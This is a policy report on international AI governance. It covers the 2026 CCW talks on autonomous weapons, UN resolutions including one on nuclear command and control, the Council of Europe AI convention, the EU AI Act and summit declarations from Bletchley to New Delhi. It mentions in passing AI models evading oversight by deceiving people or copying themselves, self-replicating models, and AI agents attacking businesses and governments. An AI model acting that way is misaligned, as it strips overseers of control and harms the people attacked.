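In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, urged states to keep the draft but identified two large gaps in it. One was that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police forces would adopt these weapons.

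The other gap concerned objects. An earlier version had restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, but the drafters had dropped this restriction by the summer of 2026. A tank remains a military objective, whereas a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying troops may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon reaches it.

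### What the group cut in September

The group weakened the text in its last week of talks. The chair removed a paragraph on the manufacture, stockpiling and transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and left the matter to future negotiations. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

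Other cuts, made at the insistence of a few states including Russia and the United States, removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports. A month earlier, the ICRC had called the requirements of predictability and reliability essential, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot control it in any useful sense.

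The group adopted the result by consensus on 4 September. It still contained a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement of human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL. But Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, did not require constant human control, and should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

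### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh met in Geneva from 16 November and had to decide what to do with the September text.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft ready to negotiate, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later, 76 had done so, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. By the time of the conference, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cited Reuters. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. Campaigners wanted them finished within a year.

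The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The United States instead proposed five years of discussions on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

Russia had given its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that IHL already applies in full and saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

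The ICRC objects to this position on practical and moral grounds. In practice, it says, commanders cannot foresee what such weapons will hit, which makes it hard to obey the law Russia relies on. Better technology could weaken this objection, and Russia's claim about reducing harm would be much stronger if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. On the moral objection, Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said that letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies was a red line and "not something that you can fix with better technology". The September text deals only with the practical objection.

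Russia's preference for national forms of control has another drawback. If each government decides what human control means, a general who approves a day-long mission with one click may meet his own country's standard, and other countries would have no agreed standard by which to criticise him.

In a compromise reached early on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts is to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

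Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The group can now write an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate allowed it only to draft elements of one. But the parties have not promised to make the instrument binding. If they finish on time, it will come fourteen years after their first meeting.

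### How one state can stop the others

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* explains. A majority favoured negotiations and could have passed a resolution in the General Assembly, but in Geneva it could not keep the word "negotiate" in the decision.

The rule also gives a state power over procedure. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, forcing the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the Convention's existing rules.

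A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so Russia and the United States could let one be adopted without joining it. They would still have reason to resist, because a protocol would give other governments and the public a standard for judging their weapons and could eventually contribute to customary law.

The majority could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997 and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could probably include the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants, but the same three countries, which are among the leading developers of these weapons, would probably not join. Russia says that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive.

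### The General Assembly's votes

The General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, which are only recommendations, have passed easily.

| Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons (78/241) | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons (79/62) | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions |
| December 2024 | Military AI (79/239) | 165 for, 2 against in committee |
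| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions |
| December 2025 | Military AI (80/58) | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command and control | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions |
| October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 for in committee |

The resolutions on autonomous weapons mostly support the talks in Geneva. In 2025 the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee went further and called for negotiating an instrument. Support for a treaty is weaker than that vote suggests, because an "instrument" need not be binding.

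The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (Resolution 79/239, 2024) was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI in general. It applies to military AI systems from before they are designed until the armed forces retire them. It covers much more than the Geneva text, including systems that support operations without being weapons, such as the language model that proposes targets. It explicitly excludes civilian AI, just as the civilian resolutions exclude military AI.

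In the preamble, the Assembly names risks such as an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for starting a war, and possible benefits including better protection of civilians. It asks for very little in the numbered paragraphs. It affirms that international law applies, encourages governments to keep talking, and requests a report from the Secretary-General on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. In the follow-up, resolution 80/58, it arranges informal exchanges in Geneva to discuss that report.

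The United States voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025 it voted against all three texts on military AI, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Israel and North Korea rarely vote together, so these countries probably didn't all have the same reason. China abstained on autonomous weapons.

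### Declarations made outside the UN

The UN General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024. Before that, governments discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

The United States led one of these efforts, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It presented a first version in February 2023 and a revised one that November. More than fifty states have endorsed the Declaration, which is not legally binding, but its ten measures are more practical than anything in the Assembly's resolutions. Under these measures, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses. Armed forces should keep their development methods open to audit, give each system explicit and well-defined uses, test it rigorously, and be able to switch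 it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

The Declaration defines AI roughly as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. This covers both image-recognition software and frontier models. The requirement of well-defined uses is easier to meet with image-recognition software, because a frontier model is valuable partly for uses that nobody specified in advance. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the Declaration.

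The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both supported a short "call to action" on responsible use. About sixty countries endorsed a longer, more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a still more detailed declaration. The United States and China did not sign it.

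### Human control over nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that both had affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese account included the same point. They signed no agreement and arranged no means of verifying compliance. It was still the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly stated a limit on the military use of AI.

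A year later, in the nuclear resolution of December 2025, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that contain AI. Nine states voted against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. China was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not vote against it.

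The resolution covers more than the statement from Lima, in which Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It applies to command, control and communications systems, which also include the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the computers that interpret their signals and the links that carry orders. For example, if AI software examines satellite data and warns that missiles are on their way, the Lima statement is satisfied as long as the president still decides whether to retaliate. Under the resolution, people would also have to control and oversee the warning software.

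The broader wording addresses a real danger. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a false warning from a machine makes the decision in person, but bases it on that warning. The broader wording is harder for a nuclear power to accept, however, because it covers some of the government's most secret systems and does not specify how much automation in them is too much.

The resolution's breadth alone does not explain the votes against it, because three of the four nuclear powers that opposed it had already accepted much of its substance. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" seems to include early warning. The first version of the Political Declaration invited other states to make the same promise, but the revised version left it out.

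The resolution's links to disarmament may explain more. Its demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", so a government that votes for it also endorses the goal of eliminating them. On the same day, 118 states voted for this resolution and 119 voted for one on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. These may not have been the same states, but the similar totals suggest that many governments treated the AI text as part of the older argument about disarmament. Britain and France opposed this resolution but did not oppose or abstain on that day's resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons.

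Biden and Xi each made a promise in return for the same promise from a rival, and neither had to change anything he was known to be doing. The resolution, by contrast, offered the nuclear powers nothing in return for agreeing to it, and most of the states that voted for it have no nuclear weapons.

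## Which agreements on AI are legally binding?

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding law on AI that binds several countries. It applies in 27 states but is not a treaty. The Council of Europe's framework convention is the only treaty devoted to AI in general. As of October 2026, it had one ratification and was not in force. Some trade agreements contain short clauses on AI, and older treaties on war, human rights and weapons apply to AI without mentioning it.

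### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union (EU), although all EU countries belong to it. The Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, helped to negotiate it.

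The convention places duties on governments, which must then deal with public bodies and companies under their own laws. It applies to AI systems from design to retirement, and its definition of AI covers both a program that ranks job applicants and a frontier model.

Article 4 requires each party to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its existing human rights obligations. Under Article 5, parties must seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including independent courts, and must seek to protect public debate. The next chapter contains seven principles:

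- respect for human dignity and individual autonomy (Article 7);
- "adequate" transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content (Article 8);
- accountability for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Article 9);
- equality and non-discrimination (Article 10);
- privacy and the protection of personal data (Article 11);
- reliability, which parties promote "as appropriate" (Article 12);
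- safe innovation, for which the convention merely calls on parties to allow supervised test environments (Article 13).

Articles 14 and 15 deal with remedies. Suppose a city uses software to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks, and an official stops a woman's payments based on its output. Her government must have measures to ensure that the relevant information about the system is on record, that she can get enough of it to contest the decision, and that she can complain to an authority. It must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The duty to provide remedies applies only as far as the state's other international obligations require a remedy, and in a way that fits its domestic law.

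Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must take account of how severe and likely the harm is, continue throughout an AI system's life, and include documentation. They must also require testing before first use, but only "where appropriate".

The last paragraph of Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not itself ban any use of AI. A government that examined live facial recognition in public places and decided to allow it would have met this requirement.

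The remaining duties are mostly about process. Parties must take account of the needs of children and people with disabilities (Article 18), seek to have important questions about AI discussed in public (Article 19), and promote digital skills (Article 20).

### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover matters of national defence. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

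The national security exemption is slightly narrower. A party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If a system has both security and other uses, the convention still covers the other uses. For example, if a police force and an intelligence agency bought the same face-recognition software, the convention would apply when the police looked for a shoplifter but probably not when the agency looked for a spy.

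Research and development is exempt until someone makes the system available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very capable model for months before most of the convention applied to it. The parties must still, as appropriate, share information about significant risks that emerge in research (Article 25).

*The AI Convention*, a report in the cybersecurity trade publication SecurityWeek, praised the treaty's intent but complained of "the usual exclusions and exemptions necessary to satisfy multiple nations".

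### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, which include most AI developers, a state must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and duties to them or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It may change this choice later.

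Norway chose the first option when it signed, and Ukraine chose the second. The EU declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies through its AI Act.

Early drafts gave states no such choice. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the versions that the negotiators released. Those from 2022 and early 2023 applied to both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and review by a human. The July 2023 draft dropped both the equal coverage of private actors and the specific rights, and later versions did not restore them. Some critics blamed the United States for weakening the safeguards, but Stoyanova notes that the governments' positions remain confidential, which makes any one state's influence hard to document.

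She also finds it hard to tell the two options apart in practice. The Council of Europe's explanatory report allows "administrative and voluntary measures" for private companies and does not necessarily require new legislation. A state that chose the second option could rely on an industry code of conduct and argue that this met its binding obligation.

### Oversight and disputes

The parties will supervise one another through a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and consider amendments. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference cannot inspect a system, order a state to change its law or impose a penalty. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the convention does not allow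 either to take the other to court without its agreement.

Article 26 leaves most oversight to each country. A party must set up or designate at least one independent and impartial body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This is one of the firmer duties because outsiders can check whether the body exists and how large its budget is.

The convention allows only one reservation, which federal states may make about the powers of their regions. But any party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

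### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, for example, the convention would bind those five parties from 1 April 2027.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification for the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, with no date of entry into force. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, in June, when the Council of Europe (2026) also reported 21 signatories.

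Only the EU has ratified the convention, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May. The European Parliament had consented on 11 March (CADE, *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention*, 2026) by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more, three of them from member states.

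The convention is open to countries worldwide, but those that did not help draft it, such as China and India, can join only after it is in force, and only if they are invited and all existing parties consent.

### Whether anyone could tell if a state had broken it

Critics of the convention find its duties too loose to test. Many of the duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can point to laws it already has. Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" let each government set the standard it has to meet. The explanatory report says the convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations. A state with a data protection law, an equality law and an ombudsman might ratify the convention without changing anything.

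The drafters deliberately made the principles general. They explained in the Council of Europe's report that states must be able to apply them flexibly in many fast-changing settings, and that parties already have detailed human rights law to fill in the content. According to Stoyanova's summary, an earlier feasibility study gave three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed rules could be premature, more states would agree to be bound by general ones, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. When North Macedonia signed the convention in May 2026, the country's justice minister, Igor Filkov, specifically praised its flexibility, the Macedonian outlet Meta.mk reported.

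Stoyanova defends the convention's abstract duties better than the drafters did. She argues that they need not be weak, because the convention requires consistency with human rights law and courts can use its principles to develop that law. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Its rulings could therefore give a vague duty of transparency a precise meaning, case by case.

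This could work for Norway or Switzerland, which must obey the court's judgments, but it would do little in the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction. The critics are largely right about those three countries, because no international body could issue a binding ruling that they had broken the convention unless they agreed to it. The convention was kept general in the hope of attracting states, with mixed results so far. It drew signatures from four continents, but no state ratified it in the first two years.

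### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, the EU's strongest form of legislation. Its authority comes from the treaties in which member states gave the EU power to make laws. A regulation applies directly in every member state without a national law, according to an EU decision published by EU Monitor. Governments adopted the Act by majority vote, so it would have bound any that voted against it. They cannot attach reservations, and a state could escape the Act only by persuading the EU to change it or by leaving the EU.

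The AI Act also places duties on companies themselves, including foreign ones. An American or Chinese developer that offers a model on the EU market must comply, even though its home government has not agreed to the Act.

The Act bans some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the Act requires measures including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements start later than the Act's other main duties.

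Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, each provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, ready for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

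Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if the compute used to train it exceeds a set amount.

Article 55 sets stricter duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate the risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk or of learning that it will. Notification can therefore be due during training, well before any release.

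A provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply even to providers that refuse.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

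By the end of November 2026, the Commission had held these powers for less than four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will use them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, as well as systems built solely for scientific research. It can cover the most capable models only if their developers want to sell in Europe.

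The EU will implement the Council of Europe convention through the AI Act and its other existing laws, so ratifying it required little change. EU members will continue to apply EU rules among themselves. The convention would add more in countries without comparable laws.

### AI clauses in trade agreements

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined in 2024. It covers matters such as electronic invoices, data flows and digital identity. Under its article on AI, the parties "shall endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI, taking account of internationally recognised principles such as transparency and fairness. Singapore's digital agreements with Australia and the United Kingdom contain similar clauses.

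The agreement is in force, unlike the Council of Europe convention, so this duty already binds its parties. But a state could meet the duty by publishing guidance that no company has to follow. The clause is more useful as a basis for cooperation, for instance if two countries want to recognise each other's tests.

Other trade clauses are more strictly binding and affect AI even though they were not written specifically for it. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids each country to demand a foreign company's source code, or algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of letting the company sell its software there. A regulator may still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection. A Canadian law that required every American developer to hand over its code before release might therefore break the agreement, but a demand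 to one developer after an accident probably would not. It is unclear whether the clause covers a model's parameters, which are numbers produced by training rather than code written by a programmer.

### Older treaties and the Security Council

A treaty that bans an act usually bans it regardless of the tools a state uses, so the Geneva Conventions already cover military AI. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights likewise protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy, whether a police officer or a program reads their messages.

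The European Court of Human Rights has already applied the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty signed in 1950, to the use of AI. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Moscow police had identified a peaceful protester with facial recognition and arrested him in the metro. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop biological weapons and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. A government that used an AI model to help design a pathogen as a weapon would clearly break it. It is less clear whether a government would break it by letting a company release a model that could give a terrorist the same help. The convention has no inspectors or court to decide the question.

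The UN Security Council could impose a binding rule on AI but has not done so. It held its first formal debate on the subject in July 2023 and has returned to it since. An older decision, Resolution 1540 of 2004, requires every UN member to have effective laws against terrorists and other non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Those laws would have to cover a group that used AI to make such a weapon, but the resolution does not specify how states should regulate AI models.

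The three scales of Abbott and colleagues show the differences between four of these instruments and the American-led General Assembly resolution of 2024. The scores are rough judgements about the texts.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | High: directly binding on companies, with fines | Medium to high: specific duties, but "systemic risk" needs judgement | High: the Commission enforces and a court reviews |
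| Council of Europe convention | High in form once in force, weakened by qualified wording | Low | Low: a conference that can only recommend |
| Biological Weapons Convention | High: a ban without exceptions for its parties | Medium: clear on weapons, unclear on AI models | Low: no inspectors or court |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, AI article | Low to medium: binding, but only a duty to endeavour | Low | Low in practice: little for an arbitrator to enforce |
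| General Assembly resolution 78/265 | Low: a recommendation | Low | Low: no body to interpret or apply it |

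## What have governments and companies promised in summit declarations?

In summit declarations, governments have promised to cooperate on AI safety, share research into the risks and widen access to the technology. Leading AI companies have promised to test their most capable models. In Seoul in 2024 they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. None of these promises is legally binding.

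The declarations have changed emphasis twice. In 2023 and 2024 governments focused mainly on severe risks from frontier AI, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. In 2025 and early 2026 they turned to access and economic growth. They returned to severe risks in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully.

| Date | Text | First participants | United States | China |
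|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | 42 countries | Yes | No |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 and the EU | Yes | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Several companies | One company |
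| February 2025 | Paris statement | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Dozens of countries | Yes | Yes |
| September 2026 | Call for human control of advanced AI | Leaders of over 20 countries | No | No |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 6 countries and 10 companies | Companies only | No |

### The OECD Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. All 36 members at the time and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil, signed up to them. The principles' stated aim was to encourage innovation and trust in AI.

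The five principles are for everyone who develops or operates AI. AI systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, be transparent enough for people to challenge a decision, and be robust and secure throughout their life cycle. Someone should also be accountable for how they work. Five further recommendations are for governments, which should fund research, build up data and computing infrastructure, adapt their policies, train workers and cooperate with one another.

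A month later the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. Governments with very different political systems could accept them partly because they were so general. The same five principles are meant to apply to a bank that uses AI to score loan applications and a laboratory that trains a frontier model.

OECD ministers revised the text in May 2024, largely in response to generative AI. They added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. They also asked for action against false information that AI amplifies and gave more weight to the environment.

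### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The Group of Seven (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Japan launched the work at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, and the leaders released the code that October.

The code lists eleven actions for developers. They should look for risks before and after release, including by asking testers to try to make the system misbehave. They should publish what the system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect the model from theft. Other actions cover labels for AI-generated content, safety research, technical standards, and safeguards for personal data and intellectual property.

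It names much more specific risks than the OECD Principles do. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination, and disinformation.

The G7 called on companies to follow the code but did not require them to, and let each government apply it in its own way. Japan still treats the code as the basis for international work on AI. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and President Emmanuel Macron of France agreed to promote AI governance in line with the Hiroshima process, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

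### Bletchley

Two days after the G7 released its code, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Russia was the most notable absentee. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had defended inviting China by arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. At the summit, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, argued that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI.

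The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and about losing control of systems whose aims did not match human intentions. They said the companies that build such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

The governments' own promises were modest. They would identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them, and develop national policies, which could differ. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that they also agreed to set up a scientific network to monitor advances in the field. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, acknowledged at the opening that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise. The declaration committed governments to studying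 the risks without agreeing on how likely they were, which helps explain why both the United States and China endorsed it.

On the second day, a smaller group met without China to discuss testing. Ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta supported a role for governments in testing the next generation of models before and after release. This went further than the declaration because it concerned particular companies and their next products.

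### Seoul and the companies' promise

South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which gave innovation and inclusion the same standing as safety. They also agreed to connect their national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave two examples of risks that could be severe. A model could give a terrorist group real help in making a chemical or biological weapon, or it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers intended to work with companies on thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and to have proposals ready for the following summit, in France. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

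The most specific promises are in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. Most of the best-known American developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. So did Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign; Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

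Each company undertook to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them;
- explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds;
- publish all this in a safety framework before the summit in France, a deadline that not all of them met.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company that cannot reduce a model's risks enough must not develop or deploy it. For example, a developer might decide that none of its models may enable an untrained person to make a dangerous pathogen. If tests show that a new model does so, and still does after the developer adds filters, the developer must not release it.

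As written, that promise is stronger than anything governments promised at the same summit. But the developer in the example wrote the threshold, chose the test and judged the result. A competitor could set a higher threshold, release a more dangerous model, and still keep the same promise. Companies were supposed to take advice from outsiders, including their own governments where appropriate, but nobody outside the company had to approve the threshold.

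### The Paris statement of 2025

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. The Logic noted that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, still called it the third summit on AI safety.

The participants set out six priorities in the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, in the version released by Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025): more accessible AI; open, ethical and safe AI; innovation without concentrating the market in a few companies; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. A note in Digital Watch's copy limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

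Founding members also launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. None of these institutions tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the statement has no thresholds like those ministers had discussed in Seoul.

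China, India, Germany and France were among the signatories. Aktuálně.cz, a Czech news site, counted 61 countries, while The Brussels Times reported 58 in *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, and gave almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He also objected to ideological interference with what AI systems produce, and said Washington intended to build the most powerful AI in the world, as Aktuálně.cz reported. The statement itself regulates nothing, so his argument was mostly about regulation in general. A British spokesperson said the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. The British government also wanted more practical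 clarity on global governance.

The hosts had other priorities. Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI and argued that AI would divide the world unless people trusted it. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and co-chair of the summit, called for open-source systems and said poorer countries should not be left behind. Von der Leyen announced a plan to invest 200 billion euros.

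Some AI safety advocates saw the statement as a retreat. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called vague pledges "a step backwards". He wanted governments to turn the voluntary promises from Bletchley and Seoul into requirements to test models before release and share the results. Olson, the columnist who quoted him in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, agreed that safety had almost disappeared from the text.

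Australia's Department of Industry (2025) viewed the statement more favorably, describing it as building on the earlier summits. The signatories praised those summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new promises on severe risks.

eTrade for all, a partnership that helps developing countries with digital trade, observed that the statement moved attention from long-term dangers to nearer ones, such as lost jobs, poor consumer protection and market concentration. A government with no AI developers of its own could reasonably care more about these than about a frontier model escaping control. But the shift was a problem because the summits had been almost the only meetings where governments and the leading companies discussed severe risks together. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that the summits might no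 longer play the role their founders had envisaged, and suggested a narrower effort focused on security.

### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 had seven themes, including safe and trusted AI. In the closing declaration, dozens of countries, including the United States and China, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

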